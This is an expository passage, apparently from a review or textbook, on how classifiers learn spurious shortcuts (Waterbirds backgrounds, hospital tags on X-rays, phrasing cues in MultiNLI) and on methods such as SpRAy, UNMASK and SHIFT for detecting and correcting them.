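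These calculations assume that the examples are independent, but frames from the same video are related. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, address this in a checklist for systems that analyse videos of operations. They collected common mistakes from 92 experts through a Delphi process, which uses repeated rounds of questionnaires to reach agreement, and added recommended practices. The mistakes concern the data, the choice of metrics, and how researchers average and report results. In their experiments, ignoring which frames came from the same video could understate the uncertainty and change which algorithm ranked first.

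A standard correction divides the number of examples by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per video and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, then 250 frames from 25 operations (m = 10) provide only as much information as about 45 independent frames. Reinke and colleagues also show that an average over all frames can hide much worse results in the two most important phases of an operation. It is therefore sensible to group results by phase, even though phase is not a property of the patient or the hospital.

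### When nobody recorded the factor

If the dataset has no labels for the suspected factor, one can try to infer the groups. A method called Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first one misclassified. It assumes that a model that has learned only the background will mostly misclassify the birds on unusual backgrounds.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this should work. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which the factor matches the label, and ε the share of predictions that differ from what the factor alone would suggest. If ε is the same for every group, the share of the errors that come from the unusual groups is

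(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, although the unusual groups make up only 5% of the data. With ε = 0.2, it falls to 17%. The method therefore depends on the first model following the factor almost completely.

Garg and colleagues' neural classification tree sends examples that the first model gets right to an "easy" branch and its errors to a "hard" branch, then trains separate outputs for each branch. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond hair received 73% of the blond men. A branch can receive most of a rare group and still consist mainly of other examples. Landbirds on land outnumber landbirds on water 19 to 1 in the Waterbirds training data, so a branch with 82% of the landbirds on water and 8% of those on land would be only about 35%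 landbirds on water.

The worst-group accuracies they report, in percent, are:

| Method | Source of the groups | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | None | None | 63.3 | 40.3 |
| **GEORGE** | Clusters of representations | None | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| **ExMap** | Clusters of heat maps | None | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| **Neural classification tree** | Early errors | None | 88.0 | 86.1 |
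| **Just Train Twice** | Early errors | Validation set | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| **Group distributionally robust optimisation** | Recorded labels | Training and validation sets | 90.7 | 89.3 |

Garg and colleagues took all of these figures except their own from earlier papers, so small differences may not mean much. They call the tree competitive with ExMap on Waterbirds, where the tree is 4.5 points behind.

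Just Train Twice infers its training groups, but researchers still need group labels on a validation set to choose between versions of the model. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that reaches 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with about 60 reference examples. The method also does well without group labels, but the paper attributes this partly to the validation pictures, which cover the groups fairly evenly because the makers of Waterbirds knew every background. Garg and colleagues chose their tree's settings on the same pictures, but most projects have no validation set that covers the groups this evenly.

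Inferred groups can also be wrong. Delzer and Bender compared models on the Follicles dataset, first using the true values of the confound and then using values inferred by SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps. With the true values, the model that did best on the validation set also did best on the test set, although the overall relationship was fragile. With the inferred values, choosing a model by its validation score worked about as well as choosing at random. They suspect that SpRAy had found a different spurious correlation, but could not check this without labels for it.

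Groups based on errors also can't be used directly to measure accuracy in an audit, because a model's accuracy on its own errors is zero by definition. The auditor has to work out what the errors have in common, label a fresh sample for that property, and measure accuracy on that sample.

### Testing at a new site

A new site can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, provided the shortcut doesn't work there. The classic demonstration is from 2018, when Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested them on new patients from these two places and on X-rays from a third hospital network in Indiana. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

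| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIH** | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| **Mount Sinai** | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| **Both** | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but a much lower one on either source alone, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. About 91% of all pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A rule that uses only the source, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, has an AUC equal to the average of these two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. A network could easily learn this rule, since another network they trained recognised the hospital system in more than 99.9% of X-rays from each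 source.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources. With equal prevalence, the network did about equally well on the pooled test set and in Indiana. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one source, the AUC rose on the pooled test set but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence for the effect of prevalence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which differences between the patients could also have caused.

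The network trained on pooled data had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, but the pooled test greatly overstated how well it would do elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The pooled network's AUC of 0.815 has a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Zech and colleagues found no significant drop in Indiana for the networks trained on a single source, but with so few cases they could have missed a moderate one.

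DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks, which did very well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where the positives and negatives came from the same region, also did much worse on the other collections.

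The size of the network did not explain the drop, because simpler models had the same problem. Infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not fully explain it either, because the drop remained when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

A good result at a new site doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut may work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both the old and new sites. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still do well at the new site. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

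Removing known confounds one by one may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks still used clues to each image's source after researchers had removed large age differences and cropped the images to the lungs. One possible clue was the X-ray machine, if a hospital used a dedicated one for its COVID-19 ward.

Later studies have added tests that help explain why performance drops. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes training models on one British collection and testing them at an independent hospital in Leeds and at a Spanish hospital. The researchers also relabelled some of the Leeds X-rays so that other kinds of pneumonia counted as positive. If a COVID-19 detector does just as well on the relabelled set, it is probably detecting pneumonia in general.

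These failures also occur outside research models. Reinke and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that hospitals used after its developer had tested it internally. It did much worse in an independent test. They also cite systems that had proved better at detecting polyps but did not improve detection of clinically relevant ones in a randomised trial. A new site can therefore also reveal problems unrelated to a confound.

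### Editing the suspected factor

An edited-input test compares each input with a copy in which only the suspected factor has changed, whereas the inputs compared in group and site tests may differ in many other ways. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs for which the edit changes the model's answer. Like an erasure test, an edited-input test needs a control, because almost any edit flips some answers. If removing the factor flips 12% of answers and an equally large but irrelevant edit flips 4%, the factor accounts for about 8 percentage points of the flip rate.

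DeGrave and colleagues used such a control. X-rays carry a small marker showing which side is left or right, and the marker's style differed between their collections. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the networks' predictions moved toward the diagnosis that went with the new marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

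Removing a factor can help some groups and hurt others, which the average conceals. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tests a bird classifier on 1,000 Waterbirds pictures, using the whole picture, only the regions the model treats as foreground, or only the rest. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Input | Average | Two groups with a usual background | Two groups with an unusual background |
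|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole picture** | 84.7 | 97.6, 98.2 | 70.5, 77.0 |
| **Foreground only** | 84.1 | 88.7, 89.3 | 78.1, 84.1 |
| **Background only** | 61.3 | 90.6, 97.3 | 30.3, 34.5 |

Removing the background hardly changed average accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by about 9 points in the usual groups and raised it by 7 or 8 in the unusual ones. The separation is imperfect because the model itself determined the foreground regions, which may include some water or omit part of the bird.

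Edits on this scale require a way to separate the factor from the rest of the input with little manual work. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector on 287 hand-labeled pictures and uses it to find the foreground in all the others. Text is harder because a habit of phrasing may not have a specific location, as a background does in a picture.

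### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the search for suspicious cues in text and the edits that test them. Their main experiment used BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. The method has four steps:

1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation.
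2. **Check the data.** The code runs on every example. A cue survives if it is significantly associated with a label, both in the examples used to find the association and in others held out to confirm it. Of 625 suggestions, 172 remained after repairs and the merging of duplicates, and the ten with the best scores went on to the next step.
3. **Screen the model.** For each cue, the method looks at examples that have the cue but not the label it usually accompanies. If the model still predicts that label more often than it does without the cue, the cue passes.
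4. **Edit the text.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

The third step compares the rates

P(ŷ = k | cue present, y ≠ k) and P(ŷ = k | cue absent)

where k is the associated label, y is the correct label and ŷ is the prediction. For negation, k is "contradiction". Suppose that a model calls 15% of the non-contradictions with a negation contradictions, but only 6% of those without one. This suggests that the model relies on negation, but sentences with negations may also be harder to understand. All ten cues passed the screening on both models, so in this experiment it filtered out nothing.

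The fourth step measures how far the model's probability for the associated label falls after the edit. It counts a cue as used if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and is statistically significant. This is more sensitive than a flip rate, since a fall from 95% to 80% would not change the answer. Nine cues met the standard on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Here are five of the ten, with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent:

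| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop (points) | Edited pairs | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than two shared words** | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| **Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first** | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
| **Negation in the second sentence** | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| **"There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second** | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
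| **"Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second** | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The last row is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data, though the claim is true in general. The drop is almost as large as for negation, but it was not significant with only 27 pairs. Detecting an effect of that size reliably at their threshold would take about 120 pairs.

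As a control, they applied the method to film reviews, where the "cues" it found were words such as "excellent" and "terrible". None of the 13 cues with enough examples had a significant effect. This is some evidence that the method avoids false alarms, but it doesn't show that the model ignored such words, because an edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive will often add another word of praise.

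### What else an edit changes

An edit that accidentally changes the correct label can make a good model look biased. A person who checked 50 of the accepted MultiNLI edits found that five had changed the meaning, for example by weakening "never" to "rarely". Suppose that 10% of the edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a perfect model lowers its probability of contradiction by 90 percentage points on each. The average drop would be 9 points, more than the 7.9 that Ravuru and Srivastava report for negation. The real effect is probably smaller, because they describe all five cases as borderline.

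Both models received the same edited texts, so drift should have affected both. But for the cue in the fourth row of the table, BERT's probability fell significantly while RoBERTa's hardly moved (p = 0.91), which drift alone can't easily explain. For cues that both models use, an auditor could make control edits that rephrase the text just as much but keep the cue.

When a text contained several of the cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. This matters most for their results on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Removing words for race, religion or sexual orientation lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points, but the same edits may also have removed insults. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one cue at a time, nine of the ten cues still had a significant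 effect on BERT.

The largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot". These words may not be a nuisance, since insults are part of what makes a comment toxic.

The cues can also define the groups used to repair a model. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to balance the data and retrain BERT's last layer, which raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labeled groups. The method can't find cues that don't fit into a line of code, such as topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa, which are old models, because earlier work had already established which cues they rely on.

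### When a benchmark stops working

Waterbirds has a similar problem with age. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, wanted to use it to test how well sparse autoencoders separate a spurious feature from the rest of a representation. Their score was

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

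They dropped it because the three image models they used, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the correlation between bird and background, which leaves the score's denominator close to zero. If balanced training would raise accuracy from 94% to 95%, for instance, a chance fluctuation of half a point changes the score by 0.5. They mention this only in passing in an appendix and give no figures, but it fits Izmailov and colleagues' earlier finding that general pretraining already provides most of what the task needs.

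*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports results for CLIP and SigLIP2, two models trained on images and text, after additional training to make their representations ignore backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when the bird and background matched in every training picture.

Other networks still fail the test. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), training on random subsets of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of only 52.3%. Giving the subsets the same group proportions as a better selection raised this to 63.7%. With the same proportions, choosing hard examples gave 52.2% and easy ones 64.0%, so accuracy also depended on which pictures from each group the network saw.

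Whether Waterbirds is still informative thus depends on the network and its training. To check, an auditor can first run the test on a version of the network trained to classify backgrounds, with its outputs relabeled as birds. This version should fail on the unusual groups. The auditor should then train the network on birds in the ordinary way and compare it with a version trained on balanced data. If these two perform almost equally well, the benchmark can't show whether a repair works on that network.

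## Finding unknown confounds with explanations and learned features

Someone has to suspect a factor before they can edit it or compare accuracy across its values. UNMASK had a language model read the training text and propose candidate factors, then checked whether the classifier used them. One can also work out which part of each input produced the classifier's answer, then look for patterns across many inputs.

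### Heatmaps and the horse classifier

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. Both recognised horses very accurately.

To see which pixels mattered, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and divides it among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this back to the pixels. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ and unit i contributed zᵢⱼ to it, unit i receives

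Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the score. A heatmap displays them as colours. Apart from a constant, the first step gives the same products of weights and units that Neuhaus and colleagues analysed with PCA.

The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag naming the photograph's source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, but the network's hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence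 than the heatmaps because they show that the tag changes the classifier's prediction.

### Spectral relevance analysis

An auditor who looks at heatmaps one at a time may not see enough of them to notice a pattern. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts them into clusters first:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
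3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to each other and cluster them.
4. Choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues described below, and have a person examine each cluster.

In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

if they are near neighbours, and zero otherwise. Let S be the matrix of these similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The method then computes the eigenvalues of

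L = I − D⁻¹S

If the heatmaps form two groups with no similarity between them, and neither group divides further, exactly two eigenvalues are zero. If the groups are slightly similar, the second eigenvalue is slightly above zero. A large jump after the k-th smallest eigenvalue therefore suggests k clusters. The first k eigenvectors give each heatmap k coordinates, which an ordinary clustering method can use to group the heatmaps.

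SpRAy found four clusters of horse pictures for the Fisher vector classifier. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with portrait pictures in one cluster and landscape pictures in the other. One confound can thus appear as several clusters, in this case probably because resizing heatmaps of different shapes puts the tag in different places.

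SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that had passed the horse test. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's output.

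Pixel heatmaps are less useful for a confound that covers the same area as the object, such as a colour cast over the whole picture. Delzer and Bender suggest instead clustering the relevances of units in a deeper layer, where the network may represent the colour and the object separately. A person can't read these relevances as a picture, but can still look at the photographs in each cluster.

### Naming shortcuts in sound recordings

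Somebody still has to work out what the highlighted parts have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, gave this job to language models. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Divide a recording into pieces of 100 milliseconds, mask different sets of pieces and record how the classifier's output changes. A second model learns to predict the output from which pieces are masked, and this gives each piece an importance.
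2. Silence everything except the most important tenth of the recording.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains. From each model's descriptions of 30 recordings per class, a text model extracts five concepts that recur in that class and are absent from the others.
4. Keep a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models led to it.

To test the method, Bolaños and colleagues paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings of the target without the accompanying sound and another on recordings with it. They counted a shortcut as learned if the second classifier did significantly better on new recordings with the accompanying sound than on those without it.

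The scores below are for the classifiers trained with the accompanying sound. Each score is the average of the share of target recordings that the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings that it correctly rejected.

| Target and accompanying sound | Score with the sound | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applause and laughter** | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
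| **Car and male speech** | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| **Liquid and female speech** | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| **Bird and wind** | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| **Dog and clock** | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The first four classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method specifically identified three of the four accompanying sounds and described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", which an auditor could recognise by listening to the recordings. It produced no false alarms about the clock, which the dog classifier had not learned to use, or about any accompanying sound in the five classifiers trained without such sounds.

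However, this counts only false alarms about the sounds that Bolaños and colleagues had chosen. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also returned "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", all of which an auditor would have to investigate. The explosion was applause that the models had misidentified, and the beep probably came from music that the masking had cut off abruptly. Crowd noise was present, since 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels, and the classifier may have relied on it.

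One of the six audio-language models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified all four shortcuts by itself, so requiring agreement made the result for wind less specific. But the researchers could only tell which model was best because they knew the answers. The main results also come from one of the twelve combinations of masking method and threshold they tried. With only five pairs of sounds, a different choice could easily change the score.

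### Sparse autoencoders

Some confounds are hard to isolate in the input. For example, a biography can reveal a person's gender through names, pronouns and many other word choices. An auditor can instead look in the model's representation for directions that each correspond to something a person can recognise.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns such directions by rewriting each representation x as a sum of a few of them:

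x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, called a feature, fᵢ(x) is how active it is on this input, b is a constant and ε(x) is the error. Training minimises

‖ε(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

averaged over many inputs. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second makes activity costly, so most features are inactive on any one input. Dhimoila and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that is entirely linear and trained only to reconstruct its input gives the same solution as PCA. A sparse autoencoder can have many more directions than the representation has numbers, and they need not be at right angles to each other.

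The squared error still favors strong factors. Suppose a feature doesn't overlap with any other feature and would need an activity of a to reconstruct its part of x perfectly. The activity that minimizes the loss is then a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. A factor that is always weaker than λ/2 can be left entirely in the reconstruction error, even if a later layer gives it a large weight.

### SHIFT

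*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used these features to repair a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The classifier's training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups and erasing gender within each profession both require examples of every combination of gender and profession, so neither would work here.

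Their method, SHIFT, uses a person's judgement instead:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature's activity were zero, and select the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person decide whether each selected feature is relevant to the task, by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the words whose predicted probabilities change most without it.
3. Set the activity of the irrelevant features to zero.
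4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

Measuring each effect exactly would require a separate run of the model for every feature, so SHIFT uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. If m is the loss and f is a feature's activity, the simplest estimate of the effect of removing the feature is −f · ∂m/∂f. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that combines gradients from ten points between the original activity and zero.

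The classifier used representations from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the representations had numbers. SHIFT selected 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. On test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the results in percent were:

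| Method | Correct profession | Predictions that follow gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original classifier** | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| **Concept bottleneck probing** | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| **SHIFT** | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| **SHIFT with further training** | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| **55 units chosen with balanced data** | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| **55 features chosen with balanced data** | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
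| **Classifier trained on balanced data** | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the middle column. Further training did not restore the reliance on gender, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. This is presumably because the removed features had carried most of the information about gender.

Concept bottleneck probing trains a probe that sees only how closely a text's representation matches each concept on a list, so somebody has to choose the concepts first. The two rows with 55 units or features show the results of removing those that most affect how well the classifier's answers match gender. Choosing them requires balanced labels, which SHIFT doesn't need. Even so, removing individual units worked much less well. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge units by hand, but gave up because almost none were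 interpretable.

This is good evidence that sparse features are better than single units for this task, but not that they are better than principal components, which Marks and colleagues did not test. Neuhaus and colleagues also had a person judge components, but they studied image classifiers and used different measures, so the results are not comparable. Concept bottleneck probing, the only probe-based method in Marks and colleagues' comparison, did worse than SHIFT.

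In principle, the person judging the features needs to know only the task, but the researchers who judged them here had created the gender confound themselves. Someone who did not suspect gender might have judged them differently. The autoencoders' errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the representations. SHIFT can estimate how much these errors affect the answer, but people can't inspect them the way they inspect features.

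### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted confounds in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The confound was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they measured

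P(prediction is j after adding the signal | prediction was not j before)

where j is the class that the signal accompanied in training. They called a model spurious if this probability was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions are heatmaps. Concept activation measures how sensitive the model's answer is to a concept that the user defines with examples. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer. For each kind, they made three comparisons:

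- **Known signal.** Does the explanation of a spurious model point to the signal when the input contains it?
- **Unknown signal.** Do the explanations of spurious and normal models differ on inputs without the signal?
- **False alarm.** Does the explanation of a normal model look like that of a spurious one when the input contains the signal?

When the signal was known, heatmaps and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur. When it was unknown, none of the methods could conclusively detect that a model relied on it. Heatmaps also sometimes made a normal model appear to rely on the signal.

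The unknown-signal test is hard for heatmaps because an input without a tag has no tag to highlight. The horse classifier's reliance on the source tag also showed only in pictures with the tag. In practice, a test set often contains the confound, so an auditor who examines enough of the set has a better chance of finding it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test clustering, which is meant to help with this search.

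They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of the three kinds of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend using the model. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that a model relied on a spurious signal. With the warning, only concept activation helped, and only for the visible signals.

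*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Such a score can measure whether an explanation contains the necessary information, but a person also has to notice that information.

An auditor can test their own procedure similarly by planting a confound in a copy of the data, training a model on that copy, and using the probability above to check that the model relies on the confound. They then ask a colleague who doesn't know about the confound to audit the model. If the colleague finds nothing, a clean result on the real model is not very reassuring.

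### Few examples and strong confounds

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy and five correction methods in a setting meant to resemble medical research, where data are scarce. For four of their five image datasets, they made two versions with 1,000 images each. In the first version, the confound matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the second, the confound was evenly split in one class but had the same value in 98% of the images in the other. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, Follicles, was too small to resample, so they used all 1,507 images.

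SpRAy's task was to work out which value of the confound each image had:

| Dataset | Task | Confound | Result of SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Squares** | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Almost all labels correct |
| **CelebA Smiling** | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark | Poor for rare groups in one version, unusable in the other |
| **CelebA Blond** | Whether a person is blond | Gender | Unusable in both versions |
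| **Camelyon17** | Whether tissue contains breast cancer | Colour cast from the hospital | Usable in one version, and for one class in the other |
| **Follicles** | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 63% to 97% correct, depending on the group |

SpRAy assigned 30 images to one rare group of the smiling dataset, but only six belonged there. The watermark may have been harder to detect than the source tag SpRAy had found on the horse pictures, because every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied, whereas the horse tag was either present or absent. The few images in each rare group may also have been too different from each other to form a cluster.

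SpRAy sometimes grouped images by features other than the ones Delzer and Bender were looking for, which were the hospital in Camelyon17 and gender in CelebA Blond. In Camelyon17, it grouped images partly covered by a black bar, all of which belonged to one class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these results as failures, but an auditor looking for unknown confounds would find them useful leads. Nobody checked whether the networks relied on the black bar or the background colour.

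Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also had to try many settings, especially different layers from which to take the relevances. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the confound could have reproduced their better results.

### Which corrections worked

They then applied each correction method to the same networks, which they had trained from random weights. Besides Deep Feature Reweighting and group distributionally robust optimisation, they tested three methods that use explanations:

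- **P-ClArC** uses labels for the confound to find its direction in one layer, then projects the representations so that they no longer vary along it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds a direction in the same way, but trains the network further with a penalty on how sensitive its answer is to that direction.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation** uses an image generator to change each picture slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher then decides whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the new picture joins the training data with its original label.

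For example, the generator might change a network's output to "smiling" by making the watermark more opaque. The teacher would label this picture "not smiling" because the mouth had not changed, and the network would then train on it with that label. Nobody has to identify the watermark as the confound. The method can also create examples for a group missing from the training data.

With correct confound labels for the methods that need them, the averages over the nine dataset versions were:

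| Method | Average accuracy across groups (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Versions with the highest average across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 64.7 | 22.3 | 0 |
| **Deep Feature Reweighting** | 68.8 | 35.8 | 1 |
| **Group distributionally robust optimisation** | 71.3 | 48.4 | 0 |
| **P-ClArC** | 75.2 | 47.9 | 0 |
| **RR-ClArC** | 78.9 | 60.5 | 2 |
| **Counterfactual knowledge distillation** | 84.1 | 63.4 | 6 |

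The winning method had important information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data for the same task. A human expert might also make more mistakes than this network on the generated pictures. Delzer and Bender have both co-written papers on this method, which makes independent replication more desirable.

Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage because its developers recommend fitting the new last layer on held-out data. Delzer and Bender instead reused training images, only 32 in most cases, to give every method the same data. The networks had usually memorised these images, which left almost no error to learn from. The method did better on Follicles, where it had 372 images. It raised worst-group accuracy there from 48.1% to 70.8%, a larger gain than any other method achieved.

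Counterfactual knowledge distillation failed on the second version of Camelyon17. Average accuracy across groups stayed at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue images were realistic and which showed cancer.

Replacing the correct confound labels with SpRAy's usually made the other methods worse. For example, RR-ClArC's average accuracy across groups on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. But on the first version of Squares, where the two sets of labels were almost identical, its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Such a large difference with nearly the same labels suggests that much of the variation was chance.

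The results depended partly on chance because settings were chosen using so few validation images. With two validation images per rare group, a network's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is really 50% accurate on each of two rare groups will get all four validation images right one time in 16, so a search over 100 such networks with independent errors would find about six with perfect validation scores on those groups. The problem is worse for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC because they have many settings to search over. On the second version of CelebA Blond, P-ClArC's validation accuracy was highest when it projected after the first layer, but its test accuracy was highest when it projected after the sixth.
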